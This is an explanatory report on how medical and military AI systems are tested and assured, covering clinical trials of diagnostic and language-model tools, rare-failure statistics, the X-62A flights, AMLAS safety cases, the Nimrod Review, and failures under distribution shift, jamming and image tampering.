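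The new version issued alerts while the old one ran silently on the same patients, which allowed a direct comparison. However, the study's definition of sepsis requires a doctor to have ordered a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order them. A live alert may therefore help create the case it predicts. Running both versions silently would have removed this doubt, although the effect was probably small because sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

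### Why most alarms can be false

At settings where the new sepsis model caught 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Even fairly good detectors can produce mostly false alarms, because most patients do not have the condition.

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 people, 20% of whom have the condition. It detects 180 of the 200 people with the condition and raises false alarms for 80 of the other 800. So 180 of its 260 alarms, or 69%, are correct. The next table applies the same detector to rarer conditions, with 100,000 people in each row.

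| How common the condition is | People who have it | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 8,000 | 69% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 9,500 | 32% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |

The detector is equally good in every row. In the last row, greater sensitivity would hardly help, because even a detector that found all 100 people would be right in only 1% of its alarms. Higher specificity would help more, but it would have to reach about 99.9% for half the alarms to be right at a base rate of 0.1%.

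The retinopathy trial is close to the top row. Among the people whom the researchers could analyse, the software raised 238 alarms, of which 173 (73%) were right. The team had recruited some people who were more likely to have the disease. Among the rest, 97 of 500 (19.4%) had it, close to the 20% in the example. In a clinic whose patients rarely have retinopathy, a much larger share of the same software's alarms would be false, and each false alarm would send someone to an eye doctor unnecessarily.

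The bottom row is more realistic for a military classifier that looks for fighters in a town, where a false alarm can get a civilian killed. The usual tests could easily hide this problem. If half the figures on a test range represent enemies, 90% of the alarms from a detector with 90% sensitivity and specificity will be correct. If one person in a thousand is a fighter in the town where soldiers use it, more than 99 in every 100 alarms will be false. Testers can guard against this by reporting false alarms per hour of ordinary street video, or by making most of the figures on the range civilians.

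### What randomised trials have found

Researchers need a comparison group to find out whether patients do better when doctors have the machine, because accuracy figures cannot show this. In mammography, researchers have a very large comparison group.

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, software scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 9 or below, two read those that scored 10, and the software marked suspicious areas for them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this method or the usual one.

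The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This measure is useful because missed cancers come to light when women fall ill. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method was not worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the method passed with an upper bound just below the limit of 1.20.

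Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 in the AI group against 93 in the control group. The counts are correct, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. It is safer to conclude that the software let radiologists do 44% less reading without making screening appreciably worse, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce.

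The software also helped radiologists find more cancers at screening, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This is probably good news, but it is hard to say how good. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 would not have caused symptoms within two years. Some would have been found at a later screening, when treatment might have been harder, and others might never have made the woman ill.

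MASAI's staged design is worth copying. Before the final analysis, the researchers checked the results for the first 80,033 women to make sure the software was not causing radiologists to miss cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports detection rates of 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. If detection had fallen, the researchers could have stopped the trial before another 26,000 women took part.

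Large trials are slow, however, and software changes quickly. MASAI tested version 1.7 of the program Transpara. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared versions 1.7 and 2.1 on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, against 87.1% for the older one, but it was no better with interval cancers. Version 2.1 is probably at least as safe, but nobody has tested this in a randomised trial of 100,000 women.

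Language models are harder to test because they advise on every kind of illness and no single outcome captures their effect. Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi, added one called AI Consult to its medical records system. It checks a clinician's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must read a red alert before they continue, but they do not have to follow it. One clinician referred a patient to a specialist because of the tool. "That child would have just gone home," she told Michigan Public (2026).

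Two studies examined how typical such cases are. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 patient visits. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. When staff phoned patients afterwards, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, the model the tool runs on.

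The second study, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), was a randomised trial with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The researchers randomised the 103 clinicians instead of the patients, because clinicians who had learned from the tool could have applied that knowledge to patients treated without it. Treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, was the outcome, and it occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not show that patients did better with the tool.

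It did find better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. Better notes don't necessarily mean healthier patients, which is the main reason to distrust studies that only grade notes. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician writes, so even a tool that prevents real mistakes may change few outcomes within two weeks.

Agweyu and colleagues write in the abstract that the tool "was safe", which is a stronger claim than the trial can support. Later in the paper, they warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm, and that finding no difference does not prove the two groups were equally safe. They cite simulations suggesting that a trial of modest effects on deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients. GPT-4o was also two years old by the time the results appeared.

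A trial can use fewer patients if it measures each one better. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers at two Nigerian clinics drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic examined and treated the same patient and judged both plans without knowing which was which, and laboratory tests checked for common conditions. Each patient serves as their own comparison, and the doctor has seen the patient as well as the notes. The design cannot show whether patients would have recovered under either plan, because the doctor provided the treatment.

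### How many clean trials are enough

Rare failures raise a separate difficulty, because a tester may see none at all. Suppose a machine fails with probability *p* each time, and that each trial is independent of the others. The probability of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below some value, the tester looks for the *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

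(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3.0. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. A hundred trials without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which would take 82 years at one a day. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

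Surgical robots are a long way from such numbers. In July 2025, a team led from Johns Hopkins University reported that its robot, SRT-H, had clipped and cut the duct and artery of all eight pig gallbladders it was tested on, without a surgeon's help. The approximation is poor for so few trials, and the exact equation gives an upper limit of 31% on the robot's failure rate.

The gallbladders were also outside the pigs' bodies, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The experiment therefore gives no failure rate for living bodies. Researchers have begun testing other robotic operations in living bodies. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) concerns a robot that learned to remove an appendix.

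The rule accounts only for chance, not for a lenient examiner or an unrepresentative set of cases, as AI Consult illustrates. Penda's own quality team audited 100 random cases from an early version and found no unsafe responses among the 99 that had enough notes to assess. By the rule, the rate of unsafe advice should therefore be below about 3%.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then had a panel of doctors review 1,469 records from the same version. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of them (7.8%), and 67 of these appeared in the clinician's final notes. Follow-up found no patients who had been harmed. The panel reviewed only the tool's longest type of response, which left more room for error, and may have judged harm more strictly. Either way, the original audit was wrong by more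 than chance can explain, which is a reason to check who assessed the results when a test is reported as clean.

### Simulation, range and operational test

Military test and evaluation also begins on a computer. In simulation, developers can run millions of engagements, including some that would be too dangerous to fly, and easily reach the 30,000 failure-free trials. But the resulting bound on the failure rate applies to the real machine only to the extent that the simulator matches real conditions.

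Range trials test real hardware on a closed site, where testers choose the targets and measure how the system performs. Much of this is developmental testing, in which engineers check the system against its specification and look for faults to fix. In operational testing, ordinary service personnel use the system under conditions as close to combat as the testers can manage, ideally against people who are trying to defeat it. A system can pass developmental testing but fail operational testing, for instance because tired soldiers cannot work its menus.

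The best-known case is the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter. The work began in August 2020, when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, staged simulated dogfights. A program from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0, but it had perfect information about its opponent's position and took head-on gun shots that air forces forbid in training because they risk a collision.

DARPA and the US Air Force then put AI programs in control of the real aircraft, the X-62A, from December 2022. In September 2023, the AI flew it in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could take over, and the aircraft had its own automatic limits. DARPA said in April 2024 that the safety pilots did not need to switch the AI off during the dogfights. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

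This was a considerable achievement in flight safety, because programs that had learned in simulation followed human training rules in a real aircraft, at speeds that left little room for mistakes. But it is weak evidence about combat. DARPA did not publish who won, the opponent was a colleague who had agreed to the exercise, and close-range duels between two aircraft are rare in modern air war.

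The flights also provide little evidence about reliability. The programme made 21 test flights up to September 2023. Even if none had included a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 13% per flight. That calculation also assumes that the system stayed the same, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the programme. Making such changes is sensible and is the purpose of developmental testing, but to measure a failure rate, a team has to freeze the software first, as the developers of IDx-DR did.

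Official guidance calls for more than the X-62A programme attempted. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous weapon systems to undergo realistic developmental and operational testing. The systems must work as intended against adaptive opponents who use countermeasures, and they must be tested again when they change. In December 2024 the Pentagon added a manual on operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Britain's Ministry of Defence issued its own rules for dependable AI, JSP 936, in November 2024, under which testing continues throughout a system's life.

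The United States has since cut the staff who apply such rules. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to oversee the armed services' tests and report on them independently. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff. He argued that much of its work duplicated what the services already did. The services still run their own operational tests, but they also want the weapons they are testing, and the Penda audit shows what can happen when an organisation evaluates its own work. The cut was also badly timed, because systems that change with every software update need testing more often.

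Medicine could learn from the principle of independent testing behind the office. US law largely bars a contractor's staff from taking part in the operational test of a major weapon the contractor makes, except in jobs they would also do in combat. In medicine, manufacturers commonly sponsor and help run the pivotal trials of their own products. Defence, in turn, could adopt medicine's practice of publicly setting the criteria for success before a test. Classification would often prevent that, but lodging sealed criteria with an independent office would serve much the same purpose.

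### In place of a randomised trial in war

A randomised trial of a weapon in combat would require commanders to give it to some units and withhold it from others by lot. Few would agree, and they would probably be right. The people the units fired at could not consent. The results would also be hard to use. Battles are few and differ greatly from each other. Units fight side by side, so a weapon given to one company affects the others nearby. The enemy would also adapt, and by the time the analysts had finished, the weapon would face tactics that the trial had not included.

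Comparing units that happened to have the weapon with units that did not is no substitute for a trial. Commanders tend to send new equipment where the fighting is hardest, so a weapon sent to prevent casualties might appear to cause them.

Armed forces can, however, randomise an exercise. They could randomly assign a targeting aid such as Athena AI to half the platoons in a mock battle. Instruments would record every simulated shot, and the organisers would know which actors were playing civilians. The Kenyan trial had 103 clinicians and thousands of patients and still could not settle whether the tool helped, so an exercise with 20 platoons would need an outcome that occurs often, such as the time taken to identify a figure or the share of civilians at whom soldiers aim. It would also need an opposing force that is free to cheat, for example by misusing the red cross. The effects of fear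 would remain unknown, because nobody in an exercise expects to die.

Silent running would transfer more readily. Software could process the video that analysts already watch and record the alerts it would have given, without showing them to anyone. This endangers nobody and tests the software on real streets with a realistic share of civilians. The difficulty is finding out afterwards whether the software or the analysts were right. In mammography, a missed cancer comes to light when the woman eventually sees a doctor. A fighter whom the software missed may reveal himself by shooting, but a civilian wrongly marked as a fighter has no similar way to expose the error. If testers then treated the analysts' own judgements as the correct answers, they would repeat the mistake of defining sepsis by billing codes. They would have to pay for independent investigation of a random sample of cases,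 including those in which nobody fired.

The case against randomising applies to weapons in combat, but most military AI has other uses. An air force could introduce software that predicts engine faults squadron by squadron, in random order, and compare the squadrons that have it with those still waiting. Every squadron would eventually get the software. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial.

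## Safety cases: arguing that a system is safe enough

A hospital or an air force needs more than test results to decide whether to use a machine. Someone has to explain why catching 87% of cases is enough, and what happens to the people the machine misses. Companies in Britain's hazardous industries usually set out that explanation in a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

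### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with a main claim, such as "the dressing robot does not bruise its user". The context limits the claim, for instance to seated adults putting on a jacket. The argument explains why the claim follows from smaller ones, in this case that the robot stops pushing at a set force and that this force is too low to bruise anyone. Each smaller claim needs evidence, such as measurements from a test rig. Engineers often draw the structure as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a standard shape for each part.

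Doubts that could overturn a claim are called defeaters. Some contradict the claim directly, as a bruised volunteer would. Others undermine the link between the claim and its evidence. Epic's evaluation of its sepsis model had this second problem because it relied on billing codes, which are a poor record of who had sepsis and when. Such problems are easy to miss because the test results still look good.

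A safety case also needs a threshold for "safe enough". British safety law generally requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable, which means that an organisation may omit a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies, where the expected evidence included proof that designers had compared several solutions against this principle. Hawkins and colleagues also allow a threshold based on how well the existing system performs. A machine that is safer than a tired doctor could meet that threshold but fail the first one because it lacks an inexpensive precaution.

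### AMLAS, stage by stage

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building a safety case for a component that uses machine learning. It has six stages, and a team that finds a problem at one stage may have to return to an earlier one.

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, the component and their surroundings | The safety requirements that the component must meet |
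| 2. Requirements | The component's safety requirements | Measurable requirements for the model, and a check that they are the right ones |
| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | Requirements for the data; separate data for development, internal testing and verification; a log and validation results |
| 4. Learning | The measurable requirements; development and internal test data | A model, a log of design decisions and internal test results |
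| 5. Verification | The model; the measurable requirements; data the developers have not seen | Verification results and a log of how the team obtained them |
| 6. Deployment | The model; the system's requirements and descriptions; realistic scenarios | Test results for the whole system, and a log of errors to expect |

Each stage also produces a piece of the argument. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, reports a total of 34 pieces of safety evidence.

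Scoping can go wrong if the team misjudges the rest of the system. Safety depends less on a cancer-detection model if a radiologist checks every X-ray independently than if she only signs off the model's answers, and the team has to allow for automation bias when it relies on her. AMLAS also assumes that the requirements for the whole system are correct, so a wrong goal, such as finding costly patients when the hospital wants to find the sickest, could pass through all six stages undetected.

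At the second stage, the team turns written requirements into measurable ones. In one example, "identify pedestrians" becomes a requirement that the box the model draws around a pedestrian be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. A single overall accuracy score would hide which errors matter. It would count misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 the same as misreading it as 30, though the first is far more dangerous.

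The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues criticise a DeepMind model for detecting acute kidney failure because 93.6% of the patients in its training data were male. It is usually impossible to collect complete data. Their example of 43 road signs, seen at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and at eight levels of obstruction, gives 16,856 combinations. The team therefore has to identify the gaps and explain why they are acceptable. Accuracy depends on the labels. In one study of retinal images, a model made 30% fewer errors when three specialists resolved their disagreements about the labels instead of taking a majority vote.

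During learning, a model can fit the quirks of its development data and then fail on new cases. Several candidate models may also pass, each better at a different task, so the team has to decide which errors it would rather accept and to record its reasons.

Verification loses its value if the developers have seen the verification data, because they can correct the model's errors on those examples without fixing the underlying weakness. The more critical the model, the more independent the verifiers should be, up to belonging to a separate organisation. A mathematical proof that tiny changes to the pixels of one image will not alter the model's answer is weak evidence of how well the model will perform in rain.

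The main danger at deployment is that an assumption no longer holds, for example when a detector tested only in daylight is used at dusk. The team must predict the model's errors and design the system to tolerate them, and must repeat this stage whenever it updates the component.

AMLAS covers safety in operation less thoroughly. It includes a claim that the system stays safe but refers readers elsewhere for much of the supporting argument. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) points out that AMLAS safety requirements always rest on the model's performance and robustness. Other properties count only if the team can link them to safety, so a hospital that wants doctors to understand a model's advice would have to show how misunderstanding it could harm someone.

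### One argument in two sectors

The AI Clinician is an experimental program from Imperial College London that recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis. According to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, its developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a program for good results, in this case when the patient was alive after 90 days. The program sorts each patient into one of 750 states every four hours and suggests a dose for that state.

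In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied the principles of AMLAS to the program. Clinical experts helped them define four hazards, each involving too much or too little of a treatment. One was giving a patient with very low blood pressure no vasopressor and almost no fluid. The table sets out an argument about that hazard beside one for a hypothetical aid that recognises hospitals and other protected sites from the air.

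| Part of the case | Sepsis recommender | Protected-site aid |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | It rarely advises leaving dangerously low blood pressure untreated | It rarely fails to flag a protected site in view |
| Context | Adults with sepsis in intensive care; a doctor decides | A stated region, camera, altitude and season; a commander decides |
| Argument | The team has set a limit for this error, and the model stays within it on unseen cases | The same |
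| Evidence about the model | Records from hospitals that played no part in training | Images of known sites in places that played no part in training |
| Evidence about its users | Doctors notice and reject bad advice | Crews do not take silence as permission to fire |
| Defeaters | Some patients tolerate low pressure, or no longer want treatment | Hospitals may be unmarked, newly moved or camouflaged; markings may be false |

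Both safety cases link a hazard to a measurable limit, and that limit to tests on unseen data, so a reviewer who knew how to check one could check much of the other. They differ in their evidence on deception and on how the system compares with people. The military case needs evidence from testers who tried to deceive the aid. The medical case can compare the program with thousands of recorded decisions by doctors, but armed forces seldom have a reliable count of the protected sites their analysts overlooked.

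The published evidence covers only part of the medical column. Festor and colleagues found that doctors had made one of the four hazardous choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points (2.2%). The original program would have made one at 20,079. After the researchers retrained it with a penalty for hazardous choices, the number fell to 18,929, 12% fewer than the doctors' total.

This is an improvement, but almost 19,000 times the retrained program still gave advice that its own developers consider "obviously" dangerous. A penalty discourages a choice but doesn't rule it out. The developers had already written the hazards as numerical conditions, so a simple filter could have withheld any advice that met one of them. If risk must be as low as reasonably practicable, a penalty alone is probably not enough.

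The comparison with doctors is also weak. When a patient had very low blood pressure, doctors left it essentially untreated 53.7% of the time. It is more likely that the definition of the hazard covers many sensible decisions than that doctors endangered patients this often. The untreated patients tended to be less ill, and Festor and colleagues acknowledge that some were at the end of life. *Artificial intelligence in health care*, which also uses the AI Clinician as its example, notes that no single blood pressure target suits every patient with sepsis.

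The counts also come from the data that trained the program, but AMLAS calls for verification on data the developers have not seen. Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or deployment, and they did not estimate what would have happened to the patients. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, found that most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment was still retrospective.

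AMLAS did not quite fit the program either, because York wrote it mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it for programs like the AI Clinician. The paper's worked example is a delivery vehicle, and trials on a physical robot are still to come.

The military context matters as much as the model. In October 2015, for example, a US gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the crew had taken off without it. A recognition aid might not have helped, since a hospital can look like any other large building from the air. A safety case for such an aid would therefore have to cover how the coordinates of known hospitals reach the aircraft and what the crew should do without those coordinates.

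### From oil platforms to hospital software

Safety cases spread in Britain largely because of accidents. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, a public inquiry recommended that offshore operators submit a safety case to the regulator, and the law has required one since 1992. The Ministry of Defence built safety cases into its contracts through Defence Standard 00-56. The definition Hawkins and colleagues use matches the wording of that standard, so a York researcher assessing hospital software uses a military definition.

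England's health service has two standards of its own, both dating from 2012. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturers of health IT systems and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy them. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that manufacturers must manage clinical risks, appoint a clinical safety officer and keep safety documents, including a hazard log and a safety case report. The hospital then writes a safety case for its own wards. This division is sensible because a manufacturer cannot know that a particular ward is short of nurses at night.

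According to Patient Safety Learning's *NHS England review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, the Health and Social Care Act 2012 requires compliance with both standards. Manufacturers that follow ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, must still meet DCB0129 where it applies. But the legal duty has not guaranteed that organisations produce safety cases. In January 2025, clinical safety officers warned that healthcare organisations' past failure to comply could put patients at risk, according to Mediformatica's news digest *DCB0160 standard*.

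NHS England is now reviewing the standards. Its *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* gives the public consultation dates as 29 June to 11 September 2026, and the existing versions remain mandatory while NHS England considers the responses. HTN's *National review opens to inform revision of digital clinical safety standards* lists among the reasons for the review a move away from "waterfall" development, in which a team finishes each stage before it starts the next. A safety case written once, at the end of development, is badly suited to software that changes every fortnight. *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (2025) raises a further problem, arguing that the frameworks for medical AI give manufacturers no consistent way to record in a safety case how a model reaches its answers.

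AMLAS connects the two sectors more directly. The reviewers of its first draft included two scientists from Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's laboratory, and Sean White of NHS Digital. *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, which White wrote with Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), then assessed the method for healthcare. According to the University of York's summary, it concluded that AMLAS matches what manufacturers already do and needs only extra guidance for health, which NHS Digital has since issued. The 2022 reviewers were not neutral, because they included someone who had helped write AMLAS and staff of two companies in the field.

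In defence, JSP 936, the 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers the ministry's AI from office software to weapons. It turns ethical principles, such as reliability and human responsibility, into duties for project teams, and makes senior officers responsible for ensuring that teams carry them out. Teams must assess ethical risks and collect evidence of dependability. The ministry's safety rules also apply, so an AI-enabled weapon still needs a safety case. Defence could usefully borrow the NHS's division between maker and user. A squadron that received the protected-site aid would add a short case of its own, covering its region, its cameras and the training of its crews. This would work only if someone in the squadron had the skill to write the case and the authority to suspend use of the aid.

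### Letting affected people choose the claims

Experts usually decide what a safety case has to show. At the 2021 conference, Christopher Burr of the Alan Turing Institute proposed participatory assurance, in which the people a system affects help choose the claims and judge the arguments. The claims can then cover privacy or clear explanations as well as physical harm. Naiseh and colleagues report that the aim is to find serious problems as early as possible, but they give no example of participants changing a claim.

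Such a change is easy to imagine for the AI Clinician. Relatives of people who have died in intensive care would probably have asked how the program treats a patient who has chosen to stop active treatment. Their question would have exposed the weakness in the definition of untreated low blood pressure before anyone counted errors.

Burr gave his talk in the defence workshop, but his method is harder to apply in defence than in healthcare because the civilians of a future war cannot be consulted. An air force could consult organisations that run hospitals in war zones. After the Kunduz hospital strike, these organisations would probably want the safety case to include a claim about unmarked hospitals whose coordinates they had already shared. But they could speak for only some of the people at risk, and secrecy might prevent them from seeing the evidence.

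### The Nimrod Review

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who led an independent review of the accident, reported in 2009 that fuel had probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct. He concluded that a competent safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss.

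Haddon-Cave found that the safety case was a paper exercise. BAE Systems had left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to the ministry. The people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years. That record was weak evidence, since engineers had added in-flight refuelling during those years and the aircraft had aged. Haddon-Cave also criticised safety cases in general for being too long, leaving out the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and sitting unread on shelves.

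This criticism applies at least as strongly to AI. A company could complete every AMLAS template without anyone looking hard for ways the system might kill someone. It could also have a language model draft most of the text, so a long safety case is even weaker evidence of careful thought than it was in 2005. A bad safety case can be worse than none, because people who feel reassured by it may not check the system when they otherwise would have.

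Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and involve the people who operate the equipment in writing them. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases". The name matters because someone who has to write a safety case already knows what it should conclude.

Independent review is the most obvious remedy, but the reviewer needs enough time, access to the evidence and the power to refuse approval. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ, which signed off work that its staff had not properly read. In 2010 the ministry set up a separate regulator for military aviation, which was a more serious response than hiring another adviser.

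A safety case can also include the counter-arguments against it, known as defeaters. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) provides standard forms for defeaters, which were discussed at workshops with the Ministry of Defence and Dstl. The writers of a case state each doubt and then either answer it or mark it as open. If the Nimrod's safety case had shown its open hazards this way on the first page, the ministry would have found them much harder to overlook. A careless team could still list only the doubts it can answer, so someone outside the team should supply some.

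Finally, a safety case has to change along with the system. Topcu and colleagues want assurance arguments to adapt continually as conditions change, in a way that everyone concerned can see. In England, the clinical standards already cover upgrades to patient record systems, according to a minister's letter quoted in Digital Health News' *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review*.

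There is little evidence on whether safety cases reduce harm. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, complained in 2011 that most papers on safety cases offered opinions or instructions but no data on whether the method worked. She also warned that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to notice the evidence that it is. Comparing accident rates before and after an industry adopts safety cases does not resolve the question, because other things can change at the same time. After Piper Alpha, for example, offshore operators also changed their equipment and management. For medical AI, the AI Clinician study shows a reduction in hazardous advice on old records, but this does not establish that deaths would fall.

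An experiment could test whether reviewers of safety cases catch mistakes. It would be smaller than a randomised trial with deaths as the outcome, which would need an enormous number of systems. Researchers could plant known faults in the safety cases for several hospital programs, give half the reviewers a list of defeaters and count how many faults each group found. Dstl could run the same experiment on military cases without publishing the cases themselves.

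## Handling changed conditions, attack and failure during operation

A safety case depends on assumptions about where and how people will use a machine, and some of those assumptions will eventually stop being true. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, an enemy may jam a navigation signal, or a battery may run flat. Designers have to plan how to detect such changes and what the machine should do next.

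### When conditions change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data that developers used to build a model and the data it processes in use. Even a difference that a person would hardly notice can have a drastic effect. In 2018, DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London published results for software that reads retinal scans and suggests how urgently each patient needs a specialist. The suggestion was wrong for 5.5% of patients when the scans came from the type of scanner that had supplied the training data, and for 46.6% when they came from another manufacturer's scanner.

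The repair was fairly easy because the software first turned each scan into a map of tissues and then based its suggestion on the map. The researchers retrained only the mapping step, using labelled scans from the new machine, and the error rate fell to 3.4%. But many image classifiers have no separate step to retrain, and these researchers already knew that the scanner had changed.

A change in the patient population is harder to spot. In spring 2020, American hospitals filled with feverish, breathless Covid-19 patients, many of whom had symptoms similar to those of sepsis, the condition Epic's model was built to predict. Across 24 hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off that April. Some of the extra alerts were probably correct, since patients were sicker on average, but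 staff could no longer assume that an alert indicated the same likelihood of sepsis as it had in January.

The US Air Force had a similar problem when the viewpoint changed. Major General Daniel Simpson said in 2021 that an experimental program had learned to find a missile in images taken from an oblique angle. When it was given images from another sensor that looked almost straight down, it was right only about 25% of the time, although its stated confidence was about 90%. New terrain can cause the same kind of failure. A detector trained to recognise vehicles in a desert may depend on their contrast with the sand, which is absent in a forest.

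Camouflage is a distribution shift that someone creates on purpose. The defence analyst Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes a DARPA project whose engineers spent six days training a robot's detector on Marines walking about, then challenged eight Marines to reach the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. The detector missed all eight. This is an anecdote about a prototype. The engineers could have added somersaults to the training data, but a real enemy would then have tried another method.

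It is unclear how often weapons fail this way in the field. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024) reviews 45 articles on autonomous weapons and lists "brittleness", or poor performance on tasks slightly different from those in training, among the main challenges. But more than half of the articles are position papers, so the review contains few measurements.

### Deliberate interference

Attackers can interfere with the signals a machine receives, the images it interprets or the data from which it learns. Jamming, which disrupts signals, can make earlier test results badly misleading within weeks. Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell, hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it against Russia. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, told Congress in 2024 that the figure fell to 6% within six weeks as Russian electronic warfare units adapted.

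Jamming leaves a gap in the data that the machine can detect. Spoofing, in which an attacker supplies a false GPS signal, is more dangerous because the receiver may report no fault. The usual defence against both is to compare GPS with another source that the attacker does not control. Motion sensors inside the vehicle need no outside signal, but their errors grow with time. Cameras can track the ground, but they work poorly in fog or over open water.

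The British programme's security node, based at Lancaster and Cranfield universities, worked on camera navigation for cities where GPS is unavailable. Its final report, TAS-S (2024), also describes ways to detect and counter altered images, which the team tried on a runway-landing system. Small changes to an image can make a classifier give the wrong answer even if a person sees nothing odd. Developers can train the model on altered images, but this protects mainly against the kinds of alteration they thought of. Checking the camera against a different sensor, such as radar, makes an attack harder because the attacker has to fool both in the same way.

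Naiseh and colleagues report that, at the 2021 conference, Gokhan Inalhan of Cranfield proposed that aircraft adapt to such attacks in real time, with continual verification and controllers that people can interpret. These aims are in tension because a controller that changes its own behaviour under attack is no longer the one that engineers verified. A simpler mechanism therefore has to limit what the controller can do.

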